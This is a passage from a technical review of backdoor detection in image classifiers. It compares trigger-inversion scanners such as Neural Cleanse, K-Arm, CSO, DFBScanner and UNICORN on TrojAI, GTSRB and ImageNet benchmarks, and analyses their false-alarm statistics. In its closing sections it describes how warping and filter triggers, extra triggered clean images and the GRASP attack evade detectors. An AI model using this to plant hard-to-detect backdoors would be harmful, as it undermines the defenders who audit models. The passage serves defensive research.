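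If many candidates' scores rise and fall together, the search has fewer than M independent chances of a false alarm. In an extreme case, the 999,000 pairs of an ImageNet model might behave like 1,000 groups, one for each target. The appropriate tail probability would then be about 5 in 100,000, and using 5 in 100 million would make the test needlessly strict.

If G is correct, dependence between candidates can't raise the false alarm rate much. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most M times the chance for a single test, however the candidates are related. With a tail probability of 5 in 100,000 and 1,000 candidates, that limit is 5%. But related candidates provide less information for estimating G, and an error in G can raise the false alarm rate.

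*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) groups the pairs by target. For each of the N targets, it fits a distribution to the values for pairs with other targets and uses it to calculate a p-value for the largest of the N − 1 values left out. It then calculates how likely a clean model would be to produce a smallest p-value at least as low as the one observed. Leaving out each target's own pairs keeps a backdoor with many sources from affecting the distribution used to test it, although both calculations still assume independence.

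A more basic problem is that clean labels may not share one distribution. A class with very distinctive features can have an extreme value in every clean model, and no choice of M corrects for that.

### Removing each class's own features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, try to widen the gap between the detection scores of the target label and clean labels. A clean label can get a high score only from its class's own features, while the trigger also contributes to the target's score. If the search avoids each class's own features, the scores of clean labels should therefore fall much more than the target's.

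The paper illustrates this with a linear classifier, in which the score of label k for input y is w_k · y. For a clean label, w_k is a weighted sum of that class's training examples, so the score is zero if y must be orthogonal to all of them. The target label's w_t also contains a poisoned example from another class, and the part of that example orthogonal to the target's own examples still gives a positive score.

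Deep networks don't separate features this neatly, so class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) uses a penalty instead:

1. For each label t, learn a mask v_t over the network's internal features, using 10 clean images of the class. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and the remaining ones should not.
2. Run the usual search for that label, but penalise inputs whose features resemble the masked features of the class.

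For an input z, the penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \max\big(0,\; \cos(S(z),\, v_t \odot S(x))\big)$$

Here D_t is the set of clean images of class t, S(x) gives the internal features of image x, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and cos is the cosine similarity. Yang and colleagues add this penalty to several detectors, including MM-BD and Neural Cleanse, without changing their other settings.

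GTSRB, with 43 classes, and a subset of TinyImageNet, with 40, had the most classes of the datasets they tested. They trained 10 clean models for each dataset and 10 backdoored models for each attack, and ran every detector five times per model. The table gives the percentage of correct results without and with CSO, averaged over the attacks. For a backdoored model, a result counted as correct only if the detector also identified the right target.

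| Dataset and detector | Clean models | Universal backdoors | Backdoors with seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | 62 → 74 | 64 → 73 | 50 → 65 |
| GTSRB, MM-BD | 76 → 86 | 64 → 83 | 46 → 79 |
| TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse | 10 → 28 | 58 → 64 | 64 → 74 |
| TinyImageNet, MM-BD | 78 → 88 | 69 → 82 | 45 → 75 |

CSO raised the detection rate and lowered the false alarm rate, which changing the threshold alone could not do. The detection rates are low partly because Yang and colleagues poisoned as few training images as each attack allowed. Even with CSO, MM-BD wrongly flagged 14% of clean GTSRB trials and 12% of clean TinyImageNet trials, although its p-value threshold is meant to give 5%. These rates are uncertain because there were only 10 clean models per dataset, but they suggest the fitted distribution was still too narrow.

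Half of the attacks with seven source classes also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes, as the makers of the TrojAI models did. On GTSRB, MM-BD with CSO detected 66% of the backdoors trained with these extra images and 92% of those trained without them. On TinyImageNet, it detected 61% and 89%. In a CIFAR-10 test with a single source class, detection fell from 96% without such images to 46% when they made up 0.3% of the training set.

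Yang and colleagues didn't test CSO on models with hundreds or thousands of labels. Going from 43 labels to 1,000 would require a tail probability about 23 times smaller for each label, so the target would have to stand out more. The defender would also need about 10,000 clean images to have 10 per class. Using fewer may cause more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD with CSO passed 96% of clean trials with 10 images per class, but 70% with one.

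## Measured accuracy and time of the shortcuts

A shortened search detects a backdoor only if the target survives any pre-screening or pre-selection, the search finishes its trigger, and the finished trigger passes the decision rule. The probability of detection is therefore

$$D = P_{\text{keep}} \cdot P_{\text{finish}} \cdot P_{\text{pass}}$$

where each factor assumes success in the steps before it. If all three are 0.9, D is only 0.73. K-Arm's known failures show how the factors differ. In TrojAI round 4, pre-screening discarded the true pair in model 18. In round 2, the true pair in model 22 stayed in the search, but the scheduler rarely chose it.

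Published accuracy figures also depend on false alarms. Let b be the share of test models that have a backdoor, and f the chance that some clean label or pair in a model passes the decision rule. The expected accuracy is

$$b\,\big[D + (1-D)f\big] + (1-b)(1-f)$$

The term (1 − D)f covers backdoored models that the detector flags because of the wrong trigger. K-Arm's tests score only the verdict on the whole model, so they count these cases as correct.

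### K-Arm on the TrojAI training models

Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with other detectors on 3,231 models from the training sets of the four TrojAI image rounds. The table gives the accuracy and the average time per model on one GPU.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
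| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| Symmetric K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

In round 2, pre-screening made K-Arm 14 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. The symmetric version, which also inverts a trigger in the reverse direction, took more than twice as long as the version with pre-screening alone but was 14 points more accurate. Only these two versions would have met the competition's limit of 600 seconds per model.

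The paper's headline speed-ups and headline accuracy come from different versions of its method. In rounds 2 to 4, the version without the symmetry check was 4.8 to 10.8 times as fast as ABS, the fastest rival. The version with the check achieved the headline accuracy and was 2.6 to 4.9 times as fast as ABS in those rounds.

The accuracy figures for rounds 2 to 4 make the detectors look better than they are because most of the models were clean. Shen and colleagues kept every clean model but left out backdoored models with colour filters, which some rival detectors can't handle. Going by their description of the training sets, this leaves 1,560 clean models and 671 backdoored ones. A program that called every model clean would have scored 70%, well above pre-selection and not far below K-Arm without the symmetry check.

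AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of models, so it gives a fairer comparison. In rounds 2 to 4, pre-selection had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. K-Arm reached 0.77 to 0.81 without pre-screening or symmetry, and 0.89 to 0.91 with both. The methods therefore still rank in the same order, and the gain from symmetry is still large.

Pre-screening can leave so few arms that a defender could run all of them to completion. In model 18, for example, it left 13 of 342 pairs. Shen and colleagues didn't test pre-screening followed by an exhaustive search, so their results don't show how much the bandit scheduler contributes once pre-screening has removed most of the arms.

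### Why an exhaustive search can score worse

An exhaustive search never drops the target and always runs the full optimisation on it, so its D should be at least as high as that of a shortcut with the same optimiser and decision rule. Yet Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of only 57% for Neural Cleanse in rounds 2 to 4. The 57% probably comes from a smaller sample, because scanning all 2,231 models at about 32,000 seconds each would take more than two years on one GPU.

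False alarms can explain the low score. Suppose that D is 0.9 for every method and that 30% of the models have backdoors, as in rounds 2 to 4. Accuracy is then 0.97 − 0.67f, so accuracies of 57%, 78% and 89% correspond to false alarms on 60%, 28% and 12% of clean models, respectively. The methods' accuracies could therefore differ by 32 points even if all three found the same backdoors.

Exhaustive search raises f because it optimises every clean label or pair so fully that more natural features look like planted triggers. A scheduler leaves most clean arms unfinished, but this protects only partially because it also prioritises arms with small triggers, so it will continue optimising a clean arm with a promising natural feature. This is consistent with the large improvement from the symmetry check. TABOR and DLTND, two other detectors that search every label, had the same problem. They took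 at least 26,000 seconds per model in rounds 2 to 4 and scored between 55% and 65%.

Reese and colleagues describe further evidence from Ex-Ray, a method that checks triggers after another scanner has found them. It identifies the internal features that distinguish the two classes on clean images, and rejects a trigger that relies on similar features. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% without changing the search. An exhaustive search with a better decision rule might therefore be at least as accurate as the shortcuts, though slower.

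Round 1 is harder to explain this way. Its models have five labels and only universal backdoors, and Shen and colleagues say that natural features rarely cause confusion for such backdoors. Even without pre-screening or symmetry, K-Arm beat Neural Cleanse by 18 points there. Part of the gap may come from the decision rule. With five labels, Neural Cleanse's outlier test can compare each label with only four others, while K-Arm uses a fixed threshold tuned on TrojAI models.

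### Results on the hidden test models

Shen and colleagues report the scores below from the competition server. NIST kept the test models secret, so these scores are better evidence than results from the training sets.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm, cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| K-Arm, AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| K-Arm, seconds per model | 290 | 290 | 232 | 201 |
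| K-Arm, rank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ABS, cross-entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| ABS, AUROC | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

K-Arm met the programme's target of 0.348 in three rounds and narrowly missed it in round 2. Its AUROC was almost the same as on the training models, so tuning on those models doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

The test sets also included colour filters, which the K-Arm paper excludes from its scope. Filters account for 889 of the 1,560 backdoored models in the training sets for rounds 2 to 4. If the test sets had a similar mix, a detector that ranked polygon triggers perfectly but scored filters at random would have an AUROC of about 0.72. The submitted program must therefore have detected many of the filters too, presumably with an additional search. Its scores show that a fast scanner can work on hidden models, but they don't isolate the effect of bandit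 scheduling.

The models had a modest number of labels, with 5 in round 1, 5 to 25 in rounds 2 and 3, and 15 to 44 in round 4.

### ImageNet models with 1,000 labels

The only K-Arm results for many more labels come from 20 ImageNet models. Seven had universal backdoors, six had label-specific ones, and seven were clean. Shen and colleagues mixed each backdoored group with seven clean models, apparently the same seven both times.

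| | Universal backdoors (14 models) | Label-specific backdoors (13 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71%, 221,000 s | unfinished, over 1,000,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 64%, 43,000 s | 54%, 171,000 s |
| ABS | 100%, 4,900 s | 100%, 389,000 s |
| K-Arm | 88%, 19,000 s | 85%, 86,000 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100%, 224 s | 85%, 2,000 s |
| Symmetric K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 100%, 4,000 s |

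For universal backdoors, K-Arm with pre-screening took under four minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse took 61 hours. That difference is almost a thousandfold, too large to be explained by the choice of models. For label-specific backdoors, the symmetric version of K-Arm took a little over an hour, while Neural Cleanse had not finished one model after about two weeks.

The accuracy figures are much less certain, because a single model changes them by 7 or 8 percentage points. The improvement from 85% to 100% with symmetry comes from two models. (The 88% in the table must be a slip or an unusual average, since 12 correct answers out of 14 would be 86% and 13 would be 93%.) A detector with a true accuracy of 81% would get all 14 models right about 5% of the time. A detector with a false alarm rate of 35% would also have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on the seven clean models.

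K-Arm's accuracy was 100% and Neural Cleanse's was 71% because Neural Cleanse misclassified four models that K-Arm classified correctly. If the two detectors were equally reliable, the same one would be right in all four disagreements about one time in eight. The false-alarm explanation makes a real difference in reliability more likely, but the ImageNet test alone is weak evidence of one.

All seven universal backdoors were in VGG16 networks and came from one attack, TrojNN, which plants its trigger by retraining selected neurons. This may have helped ABS, which looks for compromised neurons. The six label-specific models each used a different type of network.

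### The DFBScanner benchmark

Yu and colleagues compared DFBScanner, which examines only the final layer's parameters, with seven other detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The table shows the average time per model and the overall detection results for five of the eight. One of these five, BARBIE, scores how strongly the labels compete in the last part of the network. It detects whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the target label.

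| | MNIST (10 labels) | CIFAR-10 (10) | GTSRB (43) | TinyImageNet (200) | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 231 s | 383 s | 4,383 s | over 24 hours | 45.33% | 13.81% |
| FREEEAGLE | 6.4 s | 75 s | 311 s | 1,778 s | 37.92% | 12.38% |
| MM-BD | 2.0 s | 16 s | 66 s | 1,810 s | 38.67% | 21.43% |
| BARBIE | 91 s | 177 s | 3,626 s | 19,235 s | 87.85% | 59.05% |
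| DFBScanner | 1.2 ms | 1.1 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.1 ms | 97.17% | 0.95% |

The printed overall figure of 45% for Neural Cleanse is probably an error, because its results on the four datasets add up to 700 of the 1,200 backdoored models, or 58%. DFBScanner does far better than either figure.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with GTSRB shows fairly cleanly how running time grows with the number of labels, because the images are the same size and the benchmark uses the same six networks for both. GTSRB has 4.3 times as many labels. FREEEAGLE and MM-BD took 4.2 and 4.1 times as long on it, almost exactly in proportion. Neural Cleanse took 11 times as long, and BARBIE took 21 times as long, which is close to the square of 4.3.

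DFBScanner's constant running time of one millisecond depends on choosing suitable indicators for each network and dataset beforehand. The version with all 62 indicators took 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, 130 on GTSRB and 2,839 on TinyImageNet. From GTSRB to TinyImageNet, the time grew roughly with the square of the number of labels, probably because one indicator compares every label's weights with those of every other label. At that rate, a model with 1,000 labels would take a little over a minute, which is still short compared with any trigger search.

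The times exclude loading the model, which could easily take longer than a millisecond. They also exclude training the 1,024 reference models that Yu and colleagues used to configure DFBScanner. Yu and colleagues used the same models to tune the thresholds of several rival methods, so a defender with one downloaded model should expect worse scores from those methods too.

The false alarm rate of 0.95% comes from two of the 210 clean models. The full benchmark gives a better estimate because it is larger, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models. On that benchmark, DFBScanner found 97.22% of the backdoors and flagged 16 clean models, or 4.19%.

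The benchmark includes neither K-Arm nor single-pair backdoors, so it doesn't show whether DFBScanner could replace K-Arm in the search over label pairs.

### Scores from tests that already know the target

To save time on GTSRB and TinyImageNet, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two other baselines only on the presumed target label. For these runs, their table gives times for all labels but detection scores for only the presumed target label. They describe the shortcut's effect on accuracy as negligible.

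This may be roughly true for the detection rate. The test sets P_keep to 1, as a full search would, though it also removes the competition from clean labels. The effect on false alarms could be much larger, because each additional label tested is another chance for one. If each clean label had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, testing one label would flag 1% of clean models, and testing all 200 would flag 87%.

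The scores are still useful as a rough upper limit. Even with the target label given, Neural Cleanse found only 54% of the backdoors on GTSRB and 70% on TinyImageNet. Six of the ten main attacks in the benchmark use triggers such as image warping, which a small patch doesn't reproduce well. Better label selection wouldn't help much with these attacks, because the inversion fails even on the right label.

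*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) searches for triggers in other representations of the image as well as in its pixels, so that it can recover filters and warping. It inverts a trigger for every label and reports a backdoor if any trigger works on more than 90% of images. The paper measures detection only on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. For its "ImageNet" dataset, a subset with 200 labels, it reports only how often the recovered triggers work.

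Those ImageNet figures measure whether the optimisation succeeds on a backdoored model, but not how many clean labels would also pass the 90% rule. On one of the three networks, the recovered triggers for two of the eight attacks worked on 88% and 86% of images, so the rule would have missed both attacks.

Other experiments test fewer labels or pairs, as Jindal and colleagues did with their 50 candidate labels. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* calls testing all ImageNet class pairs infeasible and samples eight pairs in a clean model. Neural Cleanse took about 9 minutes per pair and the paper's own optimiser about 4. Testing all 999,000 pairs would take about 18 years with Neural Cleanse and 8 with the paper's optimiser. The optimiser's triggers also changed around 600 pixels, compared with 26,000 for Neural Cleanse.

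That optimiser improves P_finish and P_pass without changing the choice of labels. Adding it to K-Arm raised accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, or about six models. K-Arm's accuracy was already close to 90%, which left limited room for improvement.

### The TrojAI programme's conclusions

Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the programme's rounds. Only five of the 17 rounds in their results were about image classification. The others dealt with language, object detection, game-playing agents and cybersecurity.

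In the first four image rounds, the K-Arm team had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 and cross-entropies of 0.30 to 0.34. Its round 2 cross-entropy of 0.34 meets the target and is slightly better than the one in the K-Arm paper, perhaps because it comes from a later submission. Another team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61 to 0.71 AUROC in rounds 2 to 4. That team's cross-entropy in round 2 was 6.19, far worse than the 0.693 for always answering 0.5, so it was often confidently wrong. Good results therefore depend heavily on the particular method.

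The fifth image round, in 2022, had models with up to 130 classes. The only trigger inversion result listed for it is an AUROC of 0.86 and a cross-entropy of 0.48. This is worse than the best results in the earlier rounds, but the number of classes was not the only difference between the models.

The report says that K-Arm cuts scan time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and that it can "slightly improve accuracy". The K-Arm paper claims a larger accuracy gain, 31% over Neural Cleanse. Both describe the time saving as the more dependable benefit.

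Similar shortcuts worked in object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in one image, so the search covers possible positions as well as label pairs. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was 10 minutes. The ODSCAN scanner first selects a few likely label pairs, then optimises briefly and continues only with the most promising positions. It finished in a few hundred seconds, with an AUROC of 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a harder one.

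Reese and colleagues still list computation as a major limitation, along with the need for careful tuning and the assumption that triggers are small and consistent. They suggest using one of the weight analysis methods as a quick first screen and confirming its results by trigger inversion. K-Arm already follows this pattern, but its screen uses a different statistic, based on logits.

### Attacks and label counts without tests

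The evidence has its largest gap for label-specific backdoors. K-Arm's results cover TrojAI models with at most 44 labels and six ImageNet models with 1,000 labels, but nothing in between. Nobody seems to have published a full test of label-specific detection on face recognition models with thousands of labels and millions of label pairs.

For universal backdoors at 1,000 labels, the evidence for K-Arm is limited to one patch attack on one type of network. Filter and warping triggers are likely to be harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' tests of UNICORN on CIFAR-10, K-Arm detected all 20 models with patch triggers, 9 of the 20 with warping triggers and none of the 20 with filter triggers. These models had only ten labels, so the failures had little to do with the size of the search.

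Attackers can also make the optimisation harder. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds near images with the trigger, so that gradients no longer lead the optimiser to the trigger. GRASP bypassed gradient-based trigger inversion. A many-label scheduler would probably be especially vulnerable, because it gives few further rounds to a target whose trigger shrinks slowly, but K-Arm's published tests don't include such an attack.

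With models like CLIP, the attacker's target may also be missing from the defender's list. Sun and colleagues expect their method to find a similar label in that case, but all the targets in their experiments were on the list.
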